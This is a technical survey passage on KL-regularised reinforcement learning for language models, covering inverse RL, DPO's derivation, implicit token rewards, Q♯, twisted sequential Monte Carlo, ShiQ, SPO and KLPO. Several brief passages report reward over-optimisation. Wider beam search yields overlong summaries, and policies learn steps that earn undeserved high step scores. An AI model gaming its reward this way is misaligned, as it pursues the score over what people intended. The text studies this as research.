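Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes, treats a person's choices as those of a soft-optimal agent. Here β describes how noisy the person's choices are and is not set by a designer. Such an agent makes large mistakes much less often than small ones. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, someone choosing between two options takes the worse one 27% of the time if it is worse by 0.1, and 0.7% of the time if it is worse by 0.5.

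To infer the reward, one solves

max over r of min over π of { E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − β H(π) }

The inner step finds the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. The outer step raises the reward where the expert goes more often than this policy and lowers it where the expert goes less often. If drivers cover 40% of their distance on motorways and the model's policy covers only 30%, the reward for motorway driving goes up. Practitioners also restrict or penalise the reward, because otherwise many rewards would fit the expert's behaviour equally well.

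The model assumes that errors are random. A driver who wrongly believes a bridge is closed will avoid it on every trip, and the method will infer, more strongly with each trip, that the driver dislikes the bridge.

Cao and colleagues object instead that methods which weight whole paths by the exponential of their reward implicitly treat the demonstrator as caring only about immediate reward. This objection is too strong for deterministic problems without discounting, where the path weighting is exact. Kang limits the objection to problems with random transitions, where the path weighting fails.

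The nested search is also awkward to run, because every change to the reward requires a new optimal policy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the nesting by learning a single Q-function. The Q-values determine the policy through the Gibbs formula, and they determine the reward through r = Q − γE[V(s′)]. The algorithm then only has to maximise

E_expert[ φ(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)]

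The expression inside φ is the reward the Q-values imply, so the first term raises the reward for what the expert did. Subtracting V(s_0) holds down the best score any policy could achieve from the start, which stops the algorithm from raising every reward. The function φ keeps the rewards moderate, for example by subtracting a multiple of their square.

Garg and colleagues' method adds fewer than 15 lines of code to soft Q-learning. They tested it on five simulated robots, with one expert demonstration for each. On the hardest, a humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best earlier method. On the other four, it reached between 93% and 100% of the expert's score.

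On one of these robots, a one-legged hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This is consistent with the ambiguity result, because the penalty on large rewards selects one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, and on this task that one was close to the true reward. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so one can't simply reuse them in an environment with different dynamics. The same limitation applies to the middle column of the table.

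Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the unique compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the expert visits. They estimate it by fitting a policy π to the demonstrations and then subtracting from β log π the part that shaping can account for. Their bounds show that this subtraction barely amplifies the error in the fitted policy, so the main statistical difficulty is learning the policy.

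That can still take a lot of data. If the Q-values have smoothness k (roughly, the number of derivatives they have) and the state has d dimensions, the squared error falls as N^(−2k/(d+2k)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of observed steps. For k = 2, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data in 4 dimensions and 64 times as much in 20. They prove that no method can beat this rate for rewards with a fixed shaping term. These results concern the selected reward, and no amount of data from a single expert can show that it is the true one.

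### From human comparisons to the DPO loss

The standard statistical model for comparisons between two responses is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l as

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% for a gap of one point and 95% for a gap of three.

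Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this model to the token-level MDP by taking a response's reward to be the sum of its token rewards. Text generation is deterministic and γ is 1, so the path equation from the previous section applies to the whole response. The intermediate values cancel and the value after the final token is zero, which leaves

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + V(x)

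Both responses start from the same prompt x, so V(x) cancels when one subtracts their rewards. The preference probability then depends only on the policy and the reference, and one can fit the policy directly by minimising

L = −E[ log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

This is the DPO loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) had already derived it by treating the whole response as one action. In that derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also follows, the term that cancels is β log Z(x), which equals V(x). (When Rafailov and colleagues recap the earlier derivation, they leave out the 1/β in the exponent and write the last term as −Z(x). Their token-level result doesn't depend on either slip.)

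At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. To raise that chance to 73% for one response at β = 0.1, training must multiply the policy's odds of producing it rather than the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The fitted policy implies a reward for each response, up to a constant for each prompt.

### Where the cancellation fails

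The cancellation requires both responses to be complete and to start from the same prompt. If people compare unfinished responses, the soft values at the two stopping points remain in the formula. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that work on DPO has largely overlooked this state-dependent term.

They also argue that people judge unfinished work by where it is heading and what else the writer could have done, rather than by the reward so far. In the tree, A gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and B gives none, but someone who expects D to follow B may well prefer B. Kim and colleagues therefore model preferences with regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best achievable value. If optimal behaviour follows the choice, its negative regret is Q − V, the soft advantage. This is 0.183 for B and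 −0.087 for A.

These equal β log (π*/π_ref) for the two actions. If Kim and colleagues are right about how people judge, DPO's log-ratios can score unfinished responses without an extra value term, provided that the rest of the response would be optimal. When a different policy produces the rest, their method subtracts a correction for how far that policy departs from the optimal one. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human-preference data, but these gains are only indirect evidence about how people judge unfinished responses.

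Random outcomes also break the cancellation. When a model reads search results or program output, the next state differs from its average, and these differences add up:

total reward = V(x) + Σ_t β log [π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + Σ_t ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})] )

The final sum measures luck. Suppose two agents buy the same lottery ticket, and one wins a reward of 1 while the other wins nothing. Their actions are identical, so the DPO formula predicts that people prefer each record half the time. The Bradley–Terry model, applied to the actual rewards, predicts that people prefer the winner's record 73% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full records of an agent's actions could teach the agent to explore optimally, but their derivation assumes deterministic transitions. According to earlier work from 2025, described by Kim and colleagues, preference methods based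 on the optimal advantage can fail to distinguish randomness in the environment from the policy's behaviour.

### What "secretly a Q-function" proves

The full title of the 2024 paper adds that "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The Gibbs formula turns Q-values into probabilities in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in the token-level MDP, every set of Q-values is optimal for exactly one reward. They conclude that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. (Their Q-values include β log π_ref.)

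The result holds for every model, even one with random weights, so being optimal for some reward is no evidence that a model behaves well. A model that writes gibberish is optimal for a reward that favours gibberish, and a model identical to its reference is optimal for a reward of zero. Rafailov and colleagues note that the recovered reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

The reward isn't unique either. Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the Q-values, and therefore the reward. The DPO loss depends only on probabilities, so training doesn't determine the number added in each state. The implied reward also depends on the reference policy and β used to calculate it. If a model is still identical to its reference, the log-ratios are all zero, but some would be nonzero with a different reference.

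The second, more useful theorem shows that the log-ratio β log (π/π_ref) can represent any token-level reward, up to shaping, without changing the optimal policy or the predicted preferences between complete responses. DPO can therefore in principle find the optimal policy even when tokens throughout the response receive rewards. Whether it finds the policy people intended depends on the comparisons and on how the network generalises from them.

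The theorem also clarifies what a token's log-ratio means. If the reward arrives only at the end, r is zero for every earlier token, and the inverted equation becomes

β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = V(s′) − V(s)

A token's implicit reward is the amount by which it changes the soft value of the text. In the tree, choosing B raises the value from 0.587 to 0.770, so B's implicit reward is 0.183 even though its own reward is zero. This is a form of credit assignment, which means working out which steps were responsible for a result. If training reached the exact optimum, preferences between complete responses would be enough to determine the credit for every token. But real data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the credit a trained model gives depends heavily on generalisation.

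### The 2024 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model that they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. For a post about a job offer of 38,000, they took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the tokens with the errors, including the second error, even though it came after the first. They presented a few examples of this kind, called the evidence qualitative, and asked for larger studies.

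The paper also tests beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. It proves that searching for the text with the highest reward, with β log π_ref added for each token and a soft value at the end, is equivalent to searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy. Beam search on a DPO model should therefore work like a search guided by a separately trained value model.

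Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with human-preferred ones on 256 test prompts. Keeping five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 is known to favour long answers. They took this as a sign of over-optimising the implicit reward. The 2023 DPO paper had left open how such over-optimisation would appear without an explicit reward model.

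Despite the equivalence, the most probable response may not have the highest reward, as the earlier example with three answers showed. Sampling from the optimal policy is what maximises the regularised objective. Even with a perfectly trained policy, a wider search for more probable text would not necessarily give better answers.

Their last result concerned a puzzle in DPO training. One might expect the preferred responses to become more likely, but their probability often falls, while that of the rejected responses falls further. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an identity:

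E_ref[ β log (π/π_ref) ] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

At the start of training, the policy matches the reference, so the average log-ratio on text from the reference is zero. Once the policy differs from the reference, this average is negative. For example, if the reference gives two answers a probability of 50% each and training changes these to 90% and 10%, the average log-ratio is −0.511.

Practitioners commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference, so their average log-ratio should fall too. In the experiments, the implicit rewards of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell after this fine-tuning. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the preferred responses kept a positive implicit reward.

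By this explanation, falling likelihoods don't by themselves mean that training has gone wrong, since any change to the policy has this effect on the reference's own samples. But the identity doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO moves it to responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting.

### Implicit rewards as step scores

Later work used the log-ratios as process rewards, which score the steps of a solution rather than only its final answer. Training an ordinary process reward model requires people or programs to label each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes implicit methods that infer step scores without such labels, often from final outcomes.

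*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested the idea on mathematics. It trained models on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, using several losses, including DPO's. The models then scored sampled solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark to select the highest-scoring one. Of these losses, cross-entropy, which doesn't need pairs of solutions, worked best when the scores were used as weights in a vote among the solutions. Adding step-level training data did not improve results further.

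This is stronger evidence than a few coloured examples, but selecting among complete solutions doesn't directly test whether each step got the right credit. Two findings also fit poorly with the theory. In theory, a model that gives good scores is also the optimal policy for those scores, but the good scorers in the experiments did not become better at solving problems, and the only model that did was the worst scorer. Leaving out the reference model also didn't reduce accuracy on these tasks, although the log-ratio equals the soft advantage only if the reference is included.

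*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that uses implicit rewards during reinforcement learning. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a second language model learns from labels on their outcomes while training continues. This model's log-ratios provide a reward for every token. PRIME adds these token rewards to the outcome reward and compares each response with the average of the others.

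The survey also notes that step rewards in general are imperfect, so adding them up over a response accumulates their errors, and the policy can learn to produce steps that get undeserved high scores. The PURE method therefore scores a response by its lowest-scoring step. Every step up to and including that one receives the lowest score as its return, and later steps contribute nothing.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks with a binary outcome, such as right or wrong. The paper extends implicit rewards to agents that act in several steps, using one log-ratio per complete action and a recent copy of the policy as the reference. It proves that its training loss is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model whose step rewards are these log-ratios. This equivalence holds by construction even when the environment is random, but in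 that case the log-ratios may not add up to the reward the agent earned, because they leave out the luck term.

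## Training and steering language models with soft values

A designer who has a reward and a reference model can either leave the model unchanged and add soft values to its scores as it generates text, or train the model until its probabilities reflect those values.

### Adding values while the model writes

In logarithms, the Gibbs policy is

log π*(a|s) = log π_ref(a|s) + Q(s, a)/β − V(s)/β

The last term is the same for every token, so normalising the probabilities cancels it. To choose each token, one adds Q/β to the reference model's log-probability for each candidate, then exponentiates and normalises. At the root of the two-decision tree, with β = 0.1, A scores −0.11 + 5.00 = 4.89 and B scores −2.30 + 7.70 = 5.40, which gives B its optimal probability of 62%.

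A second network supplies the Q-values. It can be much smaller than the model it steers, because evaluating a partial answer is often easier than writing one, but it has to run at every token.

The result depends on which values the second network learns. Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary values, meaning the expected reward if the reference model finishes the text. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these values do not lead to the regularised optimum. In the tree, the ordinary values are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so controlled decoding picks B only 0.2% of the time.

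Controlled decoding performs one round of policy improvement on the reference. With exact values, it can't do worse than the reference on the regularised objective, but those values don't account for the better choices the model will make later. Lowering β doesn't help. As β approaches zero, controlled decoding always picks A and earns 0.5, while the optimal policy earns 1.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a tree in which the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The right branch gives a reward of 1, but only after a choice that has a 5% probability under the reference. They add that controlled decoding can also end up further from the reference than the optimal policy does, if the reference rarely goes left. But their figure for the optimal policy's distance counts only the choice of branch. The 5% choice adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, so controlled decoding ends up further away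 only if the reference is more than 20 times as likely to go right as left.

Controlled decoding and soft decoding differ more sharply when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the chance that the reference model finishes correctly after a given token. Controlled decoding multiplies the token's reference probability by exp(p/β), while soft decoding multiplies it by 1 − p + p exp(1/β). If p is 0.9 for one token and 0.1 for another, then at β = 0.1 soft decoding shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 9, and controlled decoding shifts them by e⁸, or about 3,000. Halving β leaves the soft decoding factor at about 9 but raises the controlled decoding factor to about 9 million. As β falls, soft decoding approaches the reference model's distribution conditioned on a correct answer, so its divergence from the reference levels off, while controlled decoding increasingly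 chooses tokens based on small differences in p.

### Q♯: learning the distribution of rewards

In the path form, the soft Q-value of a token is β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's completions. Q♯ ("Q-sharp") therefore trains a network to predict the distribution of rewards when the reference model finishes the text, and calculates Q from that distribution. For a 0/1 reward, the network only needs to output p, the probability that the reward is 1. For other rewards, it can predict a probability for each of several bins covering the reward range. Since the distribution doesn't depend on β, the same trained network works at any temperature β.

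Each round of training has four steps:

1. The steered model, using the current value network, writes the beginning of an answer up to a random point.
2. The reference model finishes the answer, which then receives its reward.
3. The algorithm labels every partial text after the switch with that reward and adds it to the data from earlier rounds.
4. The value network is refitted to all the data by maximum likelihood.

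The reference model has to finish the answers because the path form of the soft value averages over that model's completions. The steered model has to start them because the value network must also be accurate on texts that the steered model will write but the reference model rarely would. The training target stays fixed, whereas in soft Q-learning it changes with the network's own estimates.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the method converges to the regularised optimum if transitions are deterministic, the network can represent the true reward distribution, and the fitting procedure's errors grow slowly over the rounds. The total shortfall over K rounds then grows at most like √K, so the average shortfall goes to zero. When the reference's rewards vary little, the total grows only like log K. The proof covers a slightly different algorithm, which inserts one random token at the switch.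 The bound also includes a factor equal to the number of actions, which for a language model is its vocabulary size. The proof shows that the procedure has the right target, but gives little indication of how much data a real model needs.

The experiments tested Meta's open Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and on 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. A 1-billion-parameter network steered 8-billion-parameter reference models, with β = 0.1. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved with a single answer per problem, and KL is the divergence from the reference model, in nats.

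| Benchmark and model | Reference accuracy | Controlled decoding: accuracy | Controlled decoding: KL | Q♯: accuracy | Q♯: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 6.39 | 78.4 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 7.43 | 85.1 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 15.27 | 27.1 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 8.69 |

Q♯'s lead in accuracy over controlled decoding is small (7 to 11 problems on MATH), but its divergence from the reference is less than half as large in every row. As Zhou and colleagues lowered β on GSM8K, controlled decoding moved rapidly away from the reference, and its accuracy eventually fell below the reference's. That couldn't happen with exact values, so the fall probably comes from errors in the learned values, which a low β magnifies.

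Q♯'s learned values are also far from exact. With β = 0.1 and a 0/1 reward, the optimal policy would answer a problem correctly 99.6% of the time even if the reference model did so only 1% of the time. Q♯ reaches 27% accuracy on MATH. The gap between Q♯ and the optimal policy is much larger than the gap between Q♯ and controlled decoding.

A small network can help a much larger model. On MATH, the 1-billion-parameter network raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. For the older Llama 3 70B, the gain was about one point, and majority-vote accuracy over eight answers fell slightly. Predicting the whole distribution worked better than fitting an average by squared error, by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH in validation tests.

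Another experiment tested whether later training can undo a shortcut learned in pre-training. In the star-graph task, several paths lead out from a central node, and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to pick a first node at random and follow that path to its end, so with five paths it is right a fifth of the time. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, didn't improve on this, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it pushed down the probability of both the chosen and the rejected paths. Q♯ and controlled decoding both came close to perfect accuracy. The result favours using a separate value network over changing the model's weights, but it doesn't show that soft values are better than ordinary ones.

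### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Decoding with slightly wrong values makes each token's probabilities slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate over a long answer. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces these errors by generating many texts in parallel. After each token, it gives every partial text a weight, then draws a new set with replacement in proportion to the weights, so that promising texts are copied and unpromising ones tend to disappear.

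Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learn a "twist" function that estimates how good the completions of a partial text will be. For a KL-regularised reward, the optimal twist is exp(V(s)/β), where V(s) is the soft value of the text so far. (They write β for the inverse of the temperature.) If the reference model proposes the next token, the weight is the new twist divided by the old one:

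w = exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β)

When the reward comes only at the end, this equals the token's optimal probability divided by its reference probability.

In the tree, suppose we sample the first choice of 100 texts from the reference and ten of them start with B. The twist is about 148 for A and 2,204 for B, so resampling leaves about 62 texts that start with B. The chance that none of these continues with D is about 0.15%. If we instead drew 100 complete texts from the reference, the chance that none had B followed by D would be 37%.

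The method can also propose tokens by soft-value decoding. If the values are exact, every weight is then 1 and resampling is unnecessary. If they are wrong, the weights partly correct the errors, because the last weight uses the actual reward in place of the twist. The estimate of Z, the reference's average of exp(reward/β), is therefore unbiased however poor the twists are. With a finite number of parallel texts, the samples still follow the target distribution only approximately, and poor twists increase the number of texts needed.

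Soft Q-learning can train the twists by reducing the squared error in the soft Bellman equation. Zhao and colleagues instead propose contrastive twist learning, which raises the twist on partial texts drawn from the target distribution and lowers it on those that the current twists score highly. This heavily penalises a twist for giving a low score to the beginning of a text that would have turned out well, which matters because a text dropped early cannot be recovered. Samples from the target can be hard to get. If the reference model produces good texts reasonably often, one can generate texts from it and keep the good ones. Otherwise, the method has to use approximate samples that it produces itself.

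Sequential Monte Carlo can also measure how far a trained model is from its target. Any policy falls short of the best regularised score by β KL(π ‖ π*), but calculating this gap requires log Z. Sequential Monte Carlo gives a lower bound on log Z and, given one exact sample from the target, also an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues report that twisted sampling is effective for generating reviews with a chosen sentiment, filling in missing text, and drawing undesirable outputs from a pre-trained model, which helps in searching for its failures.

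### Training the values into the model

Steering requires running two networks whenever the model is used. Training the soft values into the model avoids this. The model's log-ratio β log (π/π_ref) can represent the soft advantage Q − V, but it does not determine the soft value V(s). Training methods differ mainly in how they supply V(s).

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), which Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, developed for RLHF, adds a small output to the network, called a value head:

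Q_θ(s, a) = β log [π_θ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + V_θ(s)

Training reduces the squared error between Q_θ and a target built from the observed rewards, so improving the Q-values automatically changes the policy. The policy starts equal to the reference, with a log-ratio of zero, so the model keeps its language ability, which a Q-network with random initial weights wouldn't have. Because the reward arrives only at the end of the response, the targets combine estimates over one, two and more tokens ahead.

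Brown and colleagues prove that each complete round of fitting is equivalent to one round of a modified PPO. The modified PPO maximises the estimated advantage minus two penalties, one for divergence from the reference with weight β, and one for divergence from the previous policy with weight β(1 − α)/α. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the targets move from the current Q-values. Schulman and colleagues proved their equivalence for single gradient steps on fresh data, while Brown and colleagues' result allows many passes over the same batch.

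The equivalence has limits. Standard PPO with a penalty measures divergence from the previous policy in the opposite direction, and the more common version clips the update instead of using a penalty. The experiments also set α = 1, which removes the penalty for leaving the previous policy. In practice, the limited number of gradient steps kept each update small.

KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar divergences when used to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and answer in a dialogue. The settings were originally tuned for PPO. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, preferred KLQ's outputs more often at every temperature tested. But each comparison used the same 32 prompts, so the agreement across temperatures is weaker evidence than it looks. The confidence intervals were wide even at the 80% level.

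### Why ordinary Q-learning on logits works badly

Any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward, so one could apply soft Q-learning to them directly. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with this and changes the Bellman equation to deal with each.

If the logits are plain Q-values, sampling from the optimal policy still requires the reference model, because its log-probabilities have to be added to Q/β. If the logits are instead trained to equal Q/β + log π_ref (Q under the other convention, divided by β), an ordinary softmax over them gives the optimal policy.

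Pre-trained logits are also a poor starting point for Q-learning, because pre-training leaves the shared constant in each state's logits arbitrary and Q-learning depends on it. Let v_ref(s) be the log of the sum of the exponentiated reference logits. If every reward is zero, the reference policy is already optimal and training should leave it unchanged. But if v_ref is 12 for one partial text and 15 for the next, the Bellman equation has an error of 3β. Training would alter the weights to remove this error and could damage the policy in the process. Clavier and colleagues therefore measure both the logits and v relative to the reference model's, which makes the initial error zero when rewards are zero. This is a form of reward shaping, so it doesn't change the optimal policy.

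The third problem is the slow backward spread of a final reward under one-step updates. ShiQ uses path consistency from each position to the end instead. For a response y with total reward R, the loss is

L = Σ_t ( R − β log [π(y_{≥t}|s_t) / π_ref(y_{≥t}|s_t)] − β[v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] )²

where s_t is the text before token t and y_{≥t} is the rest of the response. At the optimum, β[v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] is the soft value of the text. ShiQ thus stores the value in the part of the logits that has no effect on the probabilities, so it needs no value network.

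The ShiQ loss works on single responses from any source, given their rewards. Its guarantee assumes that the data cover every response the reference model could produce, which no real dataset does. In a small grid world with a reward of 4 along the path and 3 at the end, ShiQ was the only method that consistently collected both. DPO and contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) compare whole paths and missed the intermediate reward. CoPG matches differences in log-ratios to differences in reward.

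In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere with data collected in advance, ShiQ matched CoPG on single-turn dialogue, and both reached higher rewards than DPO. ShiQ did better than both on BFCL-V3, a benchmark of function calls over several turns with rewards along the way. These results suggest that token-level values help when there are token-level or turn-level rewards, and make little difference otherwise.

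### A running total from the prompt

Soft Policy Optimization (SPO) does without a learned value function. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, define the Q-value after t tokens as a running total:

Q_t = V(x) + Σ_{i=1}^{t} β log [π_θ(a_i|s_i) / π_ref(a_i|s_i)]

V(x) is the soft value of the prompt, estimated once, before training, from 800 reference answers. With this definition, every soft Bellman equation between tokens holds automatically, even for an untrained model. This is because the reference-weighted average of π_θ/π_ref over the next token is the sum of the model's own probabilities, which is 1, so the log-average of the added terms is zero. The only remaining condition is that Q after the last token equals the reward, and if this holds for every response, the policy is optimal.

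The prompt's value, V(x), determines how much the probabilities should change. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the reward was 0 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong one, and β was about 0.087, so exp(−1/β) was 1/100,000. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy makes each correct answer about 100 times as likely. If the reference model solves the problem half the time, each correct answer should become only twice as likely. Without V(x), the loss would require the same increase in both cases, which is impossible because the probabilities have to sum to one. Cohen and colleagues think that leaving out V(x), together with using a different loss, probably explains why earlier models that gave good implicit step scores were poor at solving problems themselves.

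Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on competitive programming problems, comparing SPO with a well-tuned PPO that used the same reward and β. With ten attempts per problem, SPO was more likely to produce a correct program, and its success rate rose throughout training while PPO's declined somewhat. With only one attempt, PPO did better, solving 8.4% of problems, compared with 6.0% for SPO trained on newly generated data and 6.3% for SPO when half its data were old. PPO quickly learned to write a single solution per problem, so further attempts added little.

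In theory both methods have the same optimum, so the difference in results comes from training. At that optimum, a single attempt would solve almost any problem that the reference model solves even occasionally, and neither run came close to this. Someone who can test ten programs and keep the one that works would prefer SPO, but PPO would be better if they had to submit the first program.

SPO also trained faster. PPO needs fresh samples from the latest model, so after every batch the machines that update the model have to send its weights to the machines that generate text. SPO did this every ten batches, and Cohen and colleagues report an 85% speed-up. It also learned from human solutions, answers by a 70-billion-parameter model and an earlier PPO run. It learned faster still when the researchers added estimates of the chance of success at the tokens where that chance changed most.

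### KLPO and the moving reference

When a model acts as an agent, an episode can last several minutes, so training systems keep generating episodes with an older copy of the model while they update the newest one. The usual correction for this mismatch is importance sampling, which weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the newest model to its probability under the older copy. This ratio can become extreme in long answers. If each token of a 100-token answer has become 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is 131. Methods such as PPO clip the ratio for each token, which biases the update.

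Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the older copy, called the sampler, as the reference in the KL penalty. The Gibbs policy for that penalty satisfies

β log [π*(a|s) / π_sampler(a|s)] = f(s, a) − c(s)

where f is the signal to improve, such as a reward or an advantage, and c(s) is a normalising constant. KLPO fits the left side to the right side by least squares on the sampler's own data. The old probability enters only through a logarithm, so a ratio of 131 becomes 4.9 and needs no clipping. Where other training methods have to supply V(s), KLPO replaces c(s) with the intercept that best fits the current model. When f is the sampler's ordinary advantage, its average is zero and the intercept is β KL(π_sampler ‖ π), which one can calculate from the two models' next-token probabilities.

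KLPO doesn't need a value network to estimate the advantage either. Zhang shows that the final reward can replace the advantage in the gradient. The reward differs from the sampler's expected value by noise that averages to zero, so the gradient remains correct on average, even when tools return random outputs. KLPO needs only one response per prompt, whereas methods that compare responses with each other need several.

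Fitting the sampler's advantages one token at a time generally doesn't produce the Gibbs policy for whole responses, because the advantages are calculated as if the sampler will write the rest of the text. In the tree, if the reference is the sampler, KLPO's token-level target gives B a probability of 0.2%, as does controlled decoding, while the response-level target gives it 62%.

The discrepancy comes from the normalising constants. When transitions are deterministic, the advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the sampler's value of the prompt. Multiplying the token-level targets therefore gives

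π_token(y|x) ∝ π_sampler(y|x) exp( [R(x, y) − Σ_t c(s_t)] / β )

This matches the response-level Gibbs policy only if the constants add up to the same total for every response. In the tree, a response through B includes an extra constant of 0.67, the difference between B's soft value of 0.77 and its ordinary value of 0.10. At β = 0.1, this constant lowers the odds of B by a factor of about 810. Fitting optimal soft values instead of the sampler's advantages would remove the discrepancy, but it requires learning those soft values.

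More rounds of KLPO also correct the mistake about B, since the next sampler has been trained to follow B with D. If each round reaches its target exactly, B's probability rises to 23% in the second round and 98% in the third. The third round overshoots 62% because the penalty now applies to departures from the latest sampler, not from the original reference. At the response level, ten exact rounds with the same reward give the same policy as a single round at a tenth of the temperature. A designer who wants to keep the model close to a trusted starting point would have to add a separate penalty for departing from it.

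Training directly towards the response-level target has two problems. The target includes a constant that depends on the prompt and the sampler and can't be determined from a single response. When a tool's output is random, the target also gives more weight to lucky outputs that the model can't control, as in the lottery example, so there may be no policy that can reach it. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to later work, so KLPO's practical value is still unknown.

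### How the methods compare

| Method | Data | Extra networks | Use of old data | Largest reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q♯ | Rewards for texts that the reference finishes | Separate value model | Keeps data from all rounds | 70B model, mathematics |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | A score for complete texts | Twist function | Depends on the training loss | Reviews, infilling and undesirable text |
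| KLQ | New responses with rewards | Value head | None | 1B model, summaries and dialogue |
| ShiQ | Single responses with rewards | None | From any source | 7B model, dialogue and function calls |
| SPO | Responses with rewards, and 800 reference answers per prompt | None | From any source | 8B model, programming |
| KLPO (token level) | One response per prompt, with the sampler's probabilities | None, and no fixed reference | From recorded samplers | None |

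All of these methods except KLPO also need a fixed reference model. ShiQ and SPO need it only during training, while Q♯ and twisted sampling still need it when generating text.

The clearest advantage of soft-value methods over policy gradients is that they can use old data, and SPO's speed-up and halved sampling requirements are the best evidence that this matters in practice. This advantage is limited with agents, because ShiQ and SPO rely on equations that hold along every path only when transitions are deterministic. Token-level KLPO avoids this problem, but its data must include the probabilities the sampler used.

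The evidence on quality is weaker. KLQ matched PPO's reward, while SPO was less accurate than PPO on the first attempt but produced more varied solutions. Zhao and colleagues also include PPO, as one way to train the model that proposes tokens. Q♯ beat policy-gradient training on the star graph, but its mathematics results compare it with controlled decoding and the untrained reference. ShiQ's language-model tests cover only methods that learn from fixed data. Zhou and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers train most leading language models with policy-based methods. None of these experiments shows soft-value training reaching higher rewards than a well-tuned policy gradient at the scale of those models.

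## How the temperature trades reward against closeness to the reference policy

As β falls, the optimal policy earns more reward and moves further from the reference. For a response-level reward, where the whole response counts as one action, both rates of change with respect to β have simple formulas.

### Three derivatives

Let E[r] and Var(r) be the mean and variance of the reward under the Gibbs policy at temperature β, and let KL be that policy's divergence from the reference. The algebra is simplest in terms of λ = 1/β. Since Z is the reference's average of exp(λr), differentiating its logarithm once gives the mean reward, and differentiating again gives the variance:

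d(log Z)/dλ = E_ref[r exp(λr)] / Z = E[r]

d²(log Z)/dλ² = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r)

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same pair of identities, which hold for any distribution of this exponential form. Because dλ/dβ is −1/β², the mean reward changes with temperature at the rate

dE[r]/dβ = −Var(r)/β²

The soft value is V = β log Z, so its derivative is log Z − E[r]/β. It also equals E[r] − β KL, which makes log Z equal to E[r]/β − KL. Substituting this gives

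dV/dβ = −KL

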